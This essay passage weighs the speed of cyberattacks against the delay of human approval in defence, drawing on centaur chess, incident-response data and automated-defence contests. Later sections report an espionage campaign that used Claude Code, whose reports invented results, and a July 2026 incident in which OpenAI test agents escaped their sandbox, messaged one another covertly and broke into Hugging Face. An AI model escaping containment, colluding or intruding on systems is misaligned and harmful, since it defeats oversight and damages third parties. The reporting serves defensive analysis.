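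Freestyle players dominated the first measure, with 85 of the 100 highest scores, but did slightly worse than the engines on average error. This is consistent with teams usually finding the best move but making larger errors when they missed it, although rankings of the top performances can't establish that. The engines' good results on average error came mainly from a series of test matches in which they had two hours for their first 40 moves, more time than the freestyle players had. Agreement with Stockfish is also an imperfect sign of strength, since a team that consults several engines may be more likely to choose moves that engines generally favour.

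Direct games between centaurs and engines are easier to interpret. The Freestyle Battle of 2014 had 30 entrants and a prize fund of $20,000. In each round, entrants chose whether to play as centaurs or let an engine play automatically. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had scored 53.5 points against the engines' 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. That score of 55.7 percent corresponds to a small lead of about 40 Elo points. Treating the 96 games as independent gives a plausible range from about zero to a little over 80 points.

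The centaurs also benefited from having White in 54 of the 96 games. Twenty of their 24 wins came with White. They scored about 65 percent with White and 44 percent with Black. Weighting the two colours equally cuts their lead to about 30 points. Nickel concludes that their superiority came mainly from exploiting an opening advantage and almost vanished without one.

The centaurs' lead also depended on which engine they faced. Thirty of the games were against a private engine called Cryptic, which two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on unusually powerful computers. The centaurs won four of those games, lost four and drew 22, so human judgement already gave them no measurable advantage against the best-equipped machines in the field. Their whole lead came from the other 66 games, mostly against Stockfish and Houdini. Many centaurs used two computers themselves, so human judgement was not the only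 difference between the two sides.

### An engine finishes first

In 2017 an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a $20,000 tournament open to both engines and centaurs. It is unclear whether this means centaurs had fallen behind, because it was hard to tell who was playing in which mode. Players could switch modes between rounds, and the server's records were unreliable. A participant who posted as Ozymandias on TalkChess, a computer-chess forum, checked the records and found eight mislabeled games, including some in which an apparent engine was a person entering moves by hand.

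Ozymandias, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, also recalculated the standings. He left out forfeits and disconnections. Where a player had blundered, usually through a slip of the mouse, he counted the game as a win only if the position was clearly winning, and otherwise as a draw. These were the leaders after 20 rounds, leaving out entrants who had played only one game in a given mode:

| Entrant | Mode | Adjusted score | Performance rating |
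|---|---|---|---|
| Zor | Engine | 11.5 out of 20 | 2600 |
| Soloman | Engine | 11.5 out of 20 | 2594 |
| Thomas_A_Anderson | Centaur | 11 out of 20 | 2589 |
| EtaoinShrdlu | Centaur | 11 out of 20 | 2588 |
| Regina_H.Milch | Centaur | 10.5 out of 19 | 2587 |
| Deepthroat | Centaur | 11 out of 20 | 2578 |

Two engines led, but four centaurs were within about half a point. The 11-point rating gap between Zor and the best centaur is far too small to show which was stronger over 20 games. Ozymandias says Zor was also lucky to meet two much weaker opponents, one of whom repeated a losing line that the other had played against it four rounds earlier. His adjustments are one participant's judgement, and he had a quarrel with the organisers. Still, it would be unreasonable to call these results a defeat for the centaurs.

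The way people won had changed. Ozymandias put the draw rate at 89 percent when the leaders had played 12 games. In a discussion afterwards, Thomas Zipproth, who built a library of opening moves for engines to follow, said that most wins came from mistakes in such libraries or from games against a small group of weak entrants. He advised players to avoid mouse slips, lost connections and missed games, which would otherwise matter more than anything the engines did. In *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias agreed, though he still thought that a centaur played slightly better than an engine. He called the gap among the leaders negligible and the choice between them more a matter of style than strength.

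Another player in the discussion disagreed. He said he had done better as a centaur because, when he sensed that an attack might work, he could pick an aggressive move from those the engines suggested. Ozymandias replied that the opponent's opening moves had already been poor in both of the wins the player seemed to have in mind.

### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

If centaurs lost their advantage for lack of time, they should have kept it longest in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. For a long time, hard work did help. Jon Edwards, who won the federation's 32nd world championship, gives examples in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In one of his earlier games, a leading opening manual and the engines of the day both recommended a line that won a pawn.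 The resulting endgame was a draw, because the defender could set up a blockade. Edwards found a different move that led to a winning endgame, which was too far ahead for those engines to evaluate correctly.

He thinks the arrival of neural-network engines ended this. Edwards won his title with only two wins, one of which resulted from an opponent's clerical error. In another game from that final, he tried what he considers the main remaining human hope, slow manoeuvring in a position with fixed pawns. He believed he could eventually force a decisive weakness, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50.

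The next final lasted from November 2022 to August 2025. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025), 126 of its 136 games ended in draws, and all ten wins followed the death of a player, the former champion A. S. Dronov. Ten people shared the title, each having drawn every game except the one against him. The federation couldn't find 17 qualified players willing to enter the following final, so it started that final with 15.

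By late 2025, about 98 percent of games in many correspondence tournaments were draws, according to Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025). Nickel organised a 78-game tournament, starting that November, to test whether a different scoring system could separate the players. A win earns five points. A draw earns three points for the side that finishes with more material and one for the other, or two each if material is equal. Nickel expected to wait months for the first results. A 3–1 draw will provide a new way to break ties, but it won't show that anyone has found a way to win.

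Players in Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) reported that the federation was also trying a tournament that starts from unbalanced openings. One participant looked forward to an event in which 99 percent of the games would not be draws. Such openings can reveal differences in skill that perfect defence would otherwise hide. They would also test the human contribution better than any tournament so far if the same engine played both sides of each opening, once alone and once with a person in charge.

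### Which human skills mattered

The amateurs' victory in 2005 suggested that skill at chess mattered less than skill at using engines. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch tested this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (2023), using the records of 112 players who had competed in centaur or engine tournaments up to 2017. These players also played ordinary chess, so the researchers could compare what predicted success in each format.

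In ordinary games, a player with a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation in the sample) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games this effect almost disappeared. The engine's rating made no detectable difference, probably because everyone could get a strong engine free or cheaply. A player's earlier record as a centaur did predict success, and Krakowski and colleagues treat that record as a measure of skill in working with engines. A player one standard deviation higher on this measure was about 7.6 percentage points more likely to win. The measure had no clear relation to the player's ordinary chess rating.

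In engine tournaments, people chose and tuned the engine but didn't pick the moves. Players with better records in those tournaments were also less likely to lose, although the estimate came from only 122 games. This suggests that how people prepare the machine can still affect the result after they stop making individual decisions.

Using past results to predict future results is a somewhat circular way to identify a skill, so Krakowski and colleagues also looked at how many different engines a player had worked with. Players with wider experience lost less often as centaurs. The findings also held in 2005–08, before the two groups had diverged much, which makes it less likely that they arose because strong chess players left the format once their strength stopped helping. A more basic limit is that the study compares centaurs with one another, so it can show which people make better centaurs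 but not whether any of them improve on an engine playing alone.

The findings support Kasparov's view that being a grandmaster does not guarantee skill at supervising a machine. But even the amateurs of 2005 had played for years and knew their openings very well, so it does not follow that a supervisor can do without knowledge of the field.

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) simulated centaurs by pairing Maia, a program trained to imitate fairly strong amateurs, with Leela, an engine that learned entirely by playing itself. When the two recommended different moves, a "manager" decided which to play. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, scored on a scale from 0 for losing every game to 1 for winning every game.

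When Maia and Leela were of similar strength, they scored 0.40 and 0.35 alone, and choosing between them at random gave a score in between. With a strong engine as the manager choosing between them, the team scored 0.48. Making the manager much stronger raised the team's score only to about 0.50, although that manager would have scored 0.94 playing alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that an expert manager picks moves that would be good if the expert played the rest of the game, but the weaker players have to follow them up.

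A manager that had learned only from game outcomes did better, scoring 0.54. It saw the position but not the two recommended moves, and had learned which partner tended to be more useful in different kinds of position. The researchers found that it had picked up some basic chess, such as which pieces were under attack. They infer that a centaur player who knew nothing about the game would probably fail. An "oracle" that could simulate how both partners and the opponent would continue the game scored 0.80, so the manager's choices could have been much better.

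Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with increasingly strong versions. Both kinds of manager still improved on Leela alone when the gap in strength was moderate, but neither did when it was larger. The oracle still made large gains by using Maia's moves in the few positions where they mattered most, but identifying those positions required foresight that no real manager could have.

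The simulation involved no real people, and Maia only approximates a human player. A real centaur can also do more than choose between two recommendations. Still, the simulation offers a plausible explanation for the decline of centaurs. As engines improved, chances for a person to correct them became rarer and harder to recognise, so centaurs may have lost their advantage while they still had useful ideas.

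People also learn from chess engines. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, distinguishes teams that combine human and machine abilities at the moment of decision from people who study with a machine and later decide alone. In its example, players studied with an engine and learned concepts that did not appear in the record of human games. Such study improves the person, who might then prepare or supervise better, but it doesn't restore the centaur's old advantage over the engine.

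### What carries over to a real conflict

The centaur idea became popular far beyond chess. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, spoke of "centaur warfighting". *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) cites Kasparov's idea in support of AI tools for military planners, and says that people and machines together have produced better chess than either could alone. That was true of the freestyle era, but by 2024 it no longer described the strongest chess well.

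The opposite lesson has also become popular. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that software engineers and AI were in a "centaur phase" that might be very brief. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he argued that 15 to 20 years earlier a person checking an engine's moves could beat a person or an engine playing alone, but that machines had since surpassed such pairs entirely.

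The tournaments of 2005–08 fit the first part of the claim, but "surpassed" is stronger than the later results justify. Near-universal draws show that human help no longer wins games, but not that it loses them. In 2017 the best centaurs were effectively level with the best engines. The correspondence championships can't show whether engines do better alone, because every entrant is a person using engines. The centaur phase also wasn't especially brief in chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and centaurs still seemed to have a small lead over engines in 2014, so people remained useful for well over a decade after machines became better players. There is no reason to expect the same interval in software or war, where progress may be faster or slower.

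Later games nevertheless provide some evidence that human involvement can do harm. Once the engines stopped losing, a large share of the remaining decisive games were decided by a mouse slip, a lost connection, a clerical error or, in one case, a player who could no longer make his moves. A defence that needs a person's approval similarly depends on that person being available and pressing the right button. Correspondence games also don't show how much harm waiting for a reviewer can do, because the players have days to spare.

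Chess also leaves out much of what human defenders do. Its rules are fixed and known, so an engine can practise on exactly the game it will play. For positions with seven or fewer pieces, players can look up the correct result in a complete database. An intruder, by contrast, can arrive through another company's software or use a technique that the defending AI has never encountered. People may keep an advantage for longer in unfamiliar situations, but an unfamiliar attack may confuse them too. People have beaten superhuman Go programs, so even very strong AI systems can have blind spots in board games.

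Both players can also see the whole board. The human in a centaur team could bring better judgement to a position, but no facts that the engine lacked. A hospital analyst who phones the ward can supply such facts. Chess results therefore show how well people catch a machine's errors, but little about how well they provide missing context. If people keep a lasting role in improving the decisions of a stronger machine, it is more likely to be in providing that context.

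The goal of chess is equally clear. A bishop matters only as a means to checkmate, so nobody has to decide whether winning is worth losing one. A hospital has to weigh stolen data against interrupted treatment, and a commander has to weigh a successful interception against the risk to a civilian aircraft. A stronger AI system can predict the consequences better, but that doesn't give it the right to choose between them. The decline of centaur chess is evidence about performance, but it doesn't settle who should have the authority to make these choices.

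Finally, chess has a ceiling that conflict lacks. From the normal starting position, good enough play by both sides appears to lead to a draw, so once a player can reliably draw, further improvement hardly shows in the results. A network defender has no equivalent safe result. If the attacker keeps improving, a small human contribution might keep preventing losses long after it would have stopped showing in chess results, and a small human delay might keep causing them. Chess doesn't help decide which effect is larger, because a chess player has to wait for the other side to move and an intruder does not.

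## How fast attacks move and what waiting costs

If the hospital's analyst takes fifteen minutes to approve a disconnection, the intruder gets fifteen more minutes to work. The harm depends on what the intruder can do in that time.

Most intrusions follow a similar course. The attacker gets in with a stolen password or through a software flaw, usually on a computer that holds nothing valuable, then spreads to other machines and more powerful accounts. The security industry calls this spread "lateral movement" and the time between getting in and reaching the next system "breakout time". Finally, the attacker steals data, encrypts it for ransom, or both.

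### From entry to theft

The most detailed timings come from companies that investigate break-ins and also sell defences, so they benefit when attacks look fast. CrowdStrike (2026) and ReliaQuest publish breakout times. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) draws on more than 750 incidents, and Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) on 661 cases, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, summarises investigations by Mandiant, part of Google Cloud. The figures below are for 2025, except Sophos', which cover the year to October 2025.

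| Step | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| One criminal group gets in and hands access to another | Median 22 seconds | Kutscher |
| First foothold to another system | Average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| First foothold to another system | Average 34 minutes, fastest 4 minutes | ReliaQuest |
| Entry to first attempt on the server that manages accounts | Median 3.4 hours | Sophos |
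| Entry to data theft | 72 minutes in the fastest cases | Palo Alto Networks |
| Entry to data theft | About 79 hours | Sophos |
| Time an intruder spends inside a network (dwell time) | Median 3 days | Sophos |
| Time an intruder spends inside a network (dwell time) | Median 14 days | Kutscher |

The shortest times in headlines apply to few attacks. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* presents the fall from 285 minutes to 72 as if it applied to attacks in general, but Palo Alto Networks gives it only for the fastest cases. The 22-second figure is narrower still, because it covers only attacks in which one group hands off access to another. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this happened in only 9 percent of Mandiant's investigations. The hand-off time fell from more than eight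 hours in 2022 because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection. A hospital could lose nothing in those 22 seconds, but a routine malware alert may now be the first sign of a ransomware attack.

Attackers also have different goals. A ransomware gang benefits from finishing before anyone reacts, while a spy wants to stay unnoticed. Mandiant reports that median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before being detected, rose from 11 days to 14, and that it was 122 days for espionage.

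### How long defenders take

According to Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout*, the industry's target for about a decade was to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and fix it in sixty. A team that took the full time for each step in turn would need 71 minutes, more than twice the average breakout time CrowdStrike reports.

Many teams are much slower. ReliaQuest says containing an attack takes four minutes on average with automation and 16 hours without it, although its press release gives 16 hours as an average in one place and as an upper limit in another. The company sells the automation, and organisations that automate probably differ from the rest in other ways.

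The person's decision is only part of the delay. Marcus Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech, says a response can take days because the security team that checks an alert passes it to other departments, which debate what to do before anyone acts. Some of the delay comes from fear of disrupting the business. Paul Nguyen, who runs an identity security company, says in CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* that a defender who takes down the chief executive's email worries about getting fired.

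Attackers also favor nights and weekends. Sophos found that they launched 88 percent of ransomware outside business hours, but those hours make up about 70 percent of the week, so the preference is weaker than it sounds. A clearer sign is that 37 percent of the attacks Sophos could time began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., a sixth of the day.

Faster approval would not have helped in many of these cases, because in Sophos' data the theft typically happened almost two hours before anyone detected the attack.

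### The price of a fifteen-minute approval

A simple model shows how the delay matters once an alarm has sounded. Suppose the time an intruder needs to spread is exponentially distributed with a mean of m minutes. The chance that the intruder spreads during a wait of t minutes is then

1 − e^(−t/m)

If intruders take an average of 30 minutes to spread, close to the averages CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest report, 39 percent of them spread before a 15-minute approval is finished. That share rises to 95 percent if the average is 5 minutes.

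| Wait for approval | Spread first, if the mean is 30 minutes | Spread first, if the mean is 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3% | 18% |
| 4 minutes | 12% | 55% |
| 15 minutes | 39% | 95% |
| 60 minutes | 86% | Over 99.9% |

This lets us estimate D, the harm from delay in the earlier inequality. In the case where review helped most, it reduced harm by 15.25 units per 100 proposals before counting any delay, and the analyst approved about 90 correct proposals. Suppose each of those concerned an intruder who had not yet spread, and that letting one spread does as much harm as a wrong override. If the mean time to spread is 30 minutes, a 15-minute wait lets about 36 of them spread, and review does about 20 units more harm than it prevents. The analyst would have to decide within about five and a half minutes to break even, or within 56 seconds if the mean were 5 minutes.

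Under an exponential distribution, an intruder who has been inside for an hour is no more likely to spread in the next minute than one who has just arrived. Real intruders have to look around before they spread, so the first few minutes may be safer than the model implies, and a late alarm may leave much less time. A single average can also hide the difference between, for example, scripted attacks that finish in seconds and manual ones that take hours.

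In the model, even with a mean of 29 minutes, about one intruder in 65 would spread within 27 seconds, so a company that watches many attacks should expect to see record times this short.

Approvals can also queue. If four alarms arrive together and the analyst spends fifteen minutes on each, theலast decision comes an hour after the alarm, and an attacker can cause that delay on purpose. But an attacker who has spread to a second computer may not have stolen anything yet. If that computer runs the car park barriers, disconnecting it late may still prevent nearly all the harm.

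### Waits measured in days

Defenders also have to approve repairs, which takes far longer. When a software maker publishes a fix for a flaw, it also alerts attackers that the flaw exists. Researchers or attackers may then publish a proof of concept, which is code that shows how to exploit the flaw. The hospital is exposed until it installs the fix.

CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) found that in the first half of 2026, 88 percent of the exploitation it observed of flaws with public proof-of-concept code took place within 48 hours of the code's release. Two groups that CrowdStrike links to China attacked within 24 hours of the disclosure of one critical flaw. Kutscher puts the average time to exploit a flaw in 2025 at minus seven days, meaning that attackers typically started about a week before a fix existed.

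In the 52 cases where Sophos' investigators could identify the flaw an attacker had used, the fix had already been available for a median of 322 days. More than two-thirds of these cases involved a single flaw in SonicWall's firewall software, so the median is a poor guide to flaws in general. The long delay is also compatible with the previous finding, because some attackers use a new flaw at once while others still find unrepaired systems a year later.

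Approving repairs once a month is too slow for the first group. According to Cloud Security Alliance guidance, even changing a firewall rule can take weeks or months in an organisation with a complex network. Saving a few days on such work may prevent more break-ins than responding to an alarm ten minutes sooner.

AI models can now find flaws and write the code to exploit them, and CrowdStrike expects this to shorten the time further. But Mandiant's average was already negative in 2025, before the strongest current models existed. A clearer change in 2026 is that AI can carry an attack through many steps. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated company network. MalwareTech recounts that the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, but the model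 was still improving as its computing budget rose, and stronger models have since been released. *New AI Cyber Worm Thinks Up Its Own Attacks To Infect Computers* (Harper, 2026) describes a proof-of-concept worm that uses an openly available model, running on a single graphics processor, to adapt its attacks as it spreads.

### A spying operation with human approvals

Attackers can have people in the loop too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the human operators pretended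 to be security firms testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

A person chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for a flaw, wrote code to exploit the flaw and checked that it would work. Claude reported its findings to an operator, who decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. In Anthropic's example of this phase, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

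Once inside, Claude collected passwords and worked out which systems each one opened. The operators reviewed the passwords and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. In one database theft, Claude spent two to six hours copying account details, creating a hidden account for later use and sorting the stolen data by intelligence value. An operator then took 5 to 20 minutes to approve which data to keep. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

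Claude's mistakes slowed the operation. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Like the hospital, the operators needed people to check the AI's results, partly to catch such mistakes.

The attack peaked at several operations per second, but each phase still took hours. A defender who noticed the early scanning would probably have had time for a 15-minute approval. AI helped the attackers mainly by letting a few people attack many organisations at once.

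Waiting also hurt the attackers less than it hurts a defender. Until someone notices the intrusion, an operator can pause an attack for twenty minutes and lose very little. The hospital's analyst starts work only when the intruder is already inside, so any delay gives the intruder more time to act.

Anthropic is the only source for this account, and it could see only what the group did with Claude. It also used the case to argue that defenders need AI, which it sells. *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that nobody has corroborated the account. But Anthropic has since reported more operations. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity up to August 2026, including, according to CyberScoop, a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. If newer models invent fewer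 results, attackers will have less reason to keep their own human approval steps.

### The case against "machine speed"

The Slammer worm of 2003 supports Hutchins's point that fast attacks predate modern AI. The number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. At that rate, one infected computer becomes more than 100 within a minute, which is too fast for anyone to approve each defensive action.

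Language models are also slower than ordinary code. Hutchins calculates that leading models, at 30 to 400 tokens (word fragments) per second, would take 20 seconds to four and a half minutes to assess attack data as long as his essay. WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello". AI may speed up intrusions that a person runs by hand, but the breakout times CrowdStrike reports were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

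He adds that a faster analyst doesn't help much if the rest of the organisation stays slow. If repairs take 30 minutes and the attacker needs 29, the attacker wins even against an AI that assesses alarms instantly. The defending AI also has the harder job, because an attacking AI can usually tell whether each step worked, while the defender has to find out where the intruder is and what it has taken, and keep the organisation running.

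Hutchins would remove the attacker's opportunities in advance. One Windows feature keeps passwords where an intruder who controls the computer can't read them, and another gives every machine a different administrator password. Segmentation divides a network so that computers can reach only the systems they need. At the hospital, the medication server might accept connections from the wards and the backup system but not from the billing office. An intruder in billing then couldn't reach the medication server however fast the attack moved, and nobody would have to decide anything during the attack.

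He also wants software to isolate a computer automatically after a type of alarm that is rarely false, such as one for an attempt to extract stored passwords. Most security products can already do this without a language model. He reasons that defenders can always reconnect a computer but can't undo a ransomware attack.

The vendors' own findings support much of this. Palo Alto Networks found that poor configuration or gaps in security coverage helped the attacker in over 90 percent of its incidents. Sophos found that 59 percent of its cases lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. It confirmed only one use of generative AI by an attacker all year, a fake video that the victim reported. Kutscher says most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures.

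All of that evidence is from 2025 or earlier, though, and Hutchins's claim that AI-run attacks remain extremely rare is his weakest. The flyingpenguin post agrees with his remedies but points out that his view from inside criminal operations is as hard to verify as the vendors' data. It cites an amateur in Addis Ababa who, according to published session logs, used commercial AI models to break into at least 14 companies. In July 2026, AI agents also got through the defences of a real company, Hugging Face, although they had been set off by a laboratory's test rather than a criminal gang.

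### The security leaders' reply

Many people who run corporate defences accept that human approval is now too slow. In July 2026 the security chiefs of Elastic and Deutsche Börse and a former head of the US cyber security agency CISA were among those who put their names to *After Mythos*, a white paper subtitled "Defending at Machine Speed" (Andress, Bennett and colleagues, 2026).

Google Cloud's chief operating officer said at the RSAC security conference in March 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "just too slow" in many defensive processes when an AI agent attacks (Witts, 2026, *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*). PayPal's security chief said the company removes people from the loop for threat patterns it is certain are harmful. Vodafone's security chief preferred putting people on the loop rather than in it, because nobody can review everything.

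Their proposals are often closer to Hutchins's than the slogans suggest. An executive at Palo Alto Networks told CRN that software should respond to known threats automatically and leave completely new ones to people. PayPal's rule and Hutchins's automatic isolation both remove the approval step where false alarms are rare. The two sides disagree about whether the next improvement should be more AI or a network that gives attackers fewer ways through.

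Hutchins's argument is stronger for worms and other attacks that follow familiar routes. Ordinary automation is faster than any language model, and if a route is already blocked, no one needs to respond. Neither side's speed matters much when a spy stays for four months. Once someone has noticed the intruder, fifteen minutes of careful review does little harm, and acting too quickly may reveal what the defenders know before they have found every hidden account.

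The security leaders have a stronger case when the attacker uses access that the organisation has to allow. CrowdStrike describes a criminal group that phones employees, pretends to be the IT department and takes over the accounts they use to log in to many services. The group has stolen data less than five minutes after taking over an account. It didn't need to spread to another computer, so segmentation between computers would not have stopped it, and there was no flaw to repair. Stronger login checks and tighter limits on each account would help, but employees still need to open files to do their jobs.

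Patching can't stop an attack on a flaw that has no patch yet. Access limits may contain the intruder, but if an AI attacker can try another route whenever one fails, the defender may have to respond several times in a few minutes.

Alarms that are urgent but often false are the hardest for both sides. Suppose a doctor's account starts downloading hundreds of patient records at two in the morning. It may be an intruder, or the doctor may be preparing an emergency transfer. Neither Hutchins's rule for unmistakable alarms nor PayPal's applies, because nobody is certain which it is. An AI that could tell the two apart within seconds would be valuable, if it were accurate enough. Otherwise the hospital has to choose between locking out a doctor who may need the records and leaving a possible intruder connected while someone phones to check.

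## What people still do in automated cyber defence

Deciding whether to lock a doctor's account is a small part of defending a hospital's network. Defenders have to find and repair flaws in their software, detect and contain intrusions, and restore what the intruder damaged. Machines now do much of the work in all five tasks. People still make different decisions in each, and the harm from a slow or bad decision also varies by task.

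### Finding and repairing flaws

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged the first big test of defence without people in 2016. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, seven machines received programs with hidden flaws. Each machine had to find the flaws, repair its own copies of the programs and attack its opponents' copies. The machines' builders could not intervene. A program's score in each round was the product of three numbers, which measured how well it still worked, whether it withstood attacks, and how many opponents the machine successfully attacked. Installing a repaired version took the program offline for a round, so an unnecessary repair lost points even if it was perfect.

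Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize, although a fault partway through stopped it from working properly. It then entered the main contest at the DEF CON hacking conference, where 15 teams attacked one another's programs and defended their own. Mayhem was ahead of human teams at some points but finished last. The other teams used their own software tools, so the result shows people with machines beating a machine alone, as the centaurs did in the early chess tournaments.

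DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested systems built around language models on real open-source software. The organisers planted flaws in it, and a repair counted if it removed the flaw and the program still passed its tests. DARPA reported that in the final, seven systems working without human help found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and repaired 11.

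Outside contests, people decide whether to use automated repairs. The maintainers of an open-source program have to accept a change before users receive it, and passing the tests shows only that the program still does what somebody thought to test. A hospital that uses the program then has to decide when to install the new version. The update may require a restart of the medication server, or it may stop an old infusion pump from connecting to the server. An AI system given only the program's code has no information about the pump.

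People also check what the machines find. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared how well ten professionals and several AI agents found flaws in a university network of about 8,000 computers. The best agent came second overall, but 18 percent of its reports were invalid. Models have since improved and probably produce fewer invalid reports, but they also produce many more reports in total, and people still have to choose which flaws to fix first.

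### Agents on both sides

Newer contests have put AI agents on both sides at once. *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025) ran agents through 23 "capture the flag" games, in which attackers try to steal a hidden piece of text from a computer. The defending agents repaired the flaw in 54.3 percent of cases and the attackers gained access in 28.3 percent, so defence appeared to be easier.

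That advantage depends on what counts as a successful defence. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9 percent when only repairs that also kept the service running were counted, and to 15.2 percent when the defender also had to prevent every intrusion. By these stricter measures, the defenders no longer had a clear lead. The stricter measures matter to a hospital because it needs its medication server to keep working as well as be secure.

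The widely repeated claim that agents guided by game theory now outperform human experts appears to come from *A Game-Theoretic AI for Guiding Attack and Defense* (2026), by the security company Alias Robotics and academic partners. Their software reads an agent's working notes and draws an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take from an entry point to a target. It then calculates a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither the attacker nor the defender would gain by changing alone, and gives the agent a short summary of what the equilibrium implies.

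In 44 trial attacks, the summary raised the agents' success rate from 20.0 to 42.9 percent. In games of attack and defence against other AI agents, a team whose attacking and defending agents shared one summary won about twice as often as it lost when its opponents had no guidance. It won 3.7 times as often as it lost against teams whose agents each had separate guidance.

The software reproduced 70 to 90 percent of the structure of human experts' attack graphs and worked 60 to 245 times faster. This is useful to a defender who needs a graph during an attack, but it doesn't show that guided agents would beat experts in a contest, because the comparison covered only the graphs.

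None of these contests ran the same agents against the same opponents with and without a person in charge, so they can't show whether a person would improve a strong defending agent today. They do show how much machines can do alone, and the 2016 contest at DEF CON showed how far that fell short of what skilled people with tools could do.

### Three days in July

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a real company divided the other three tasks between people and machines. The attackers were OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside study based largely on the agents' own transcripts, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

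Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions. The first was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions down by day.

| Day | Recovered actions | What the agents were mainly doing |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping from OpenAI's test environment and setting up a base outside it |
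| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Scouting |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and taking control of more machines |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and reaching source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep their access and cleaning up |

Accounts of a four-day intrusion start from the escape, but OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's own production systems to 11–13 July. According to the report, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrator access across several clusters (groups of computers managed together).

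Some of the steps were much faster. According to noze, the agents had full control of one machine by 19:53 on Saturday and were spreading to ten more. At 21:23 they joined the company's private network with a key they had found. At 22:43 a single stolen credential gave them access to several clusters, because someone had mistakenly given it far too much access.

### An alert that woke nobody

Over several days, Hugging Face's defences blocked many of the agents' attempts to trick its servers into fetching forbidden addresses. But Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* notes that nobody investigated the blocked attempts. Security systems often log such events as information only because the defence worked, but an attacker that never tires can keep trying.

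Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring also connected the separate signals and recognised an attack. According to the company's disclosure, this correlation exposed the break-in, although noze's reading is that the signals were never connected while the attack was running. Miggo, a security company, reports that the system did not rate the alert as serious enough to page the on-call team. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that its staff did not respond until Sunday or Monday.

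Companies let software rank security alarms, and people see only the top of the list, because there are too many to check. Suppose a company records a million harmless events a day and ten that belong to an attack. A detector that flags 99 percent of the hostile events and only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones will raise about 1,010 alarms a day, of which ten are real. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 84 hours of work a day.

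People still decide how serious an alert must be before it pages someone at the weekend. They make this decision long before an attack, and it can matter more than any later approval. During the fastest hours of the Hugging Face attack, human review wasn't delaying the defence, because the software had not yet got anyone's attention. If the alert came early in those 13 hours, someone paged within minutes could have studied it for an hour and still acted before the agents controlled the clusters.

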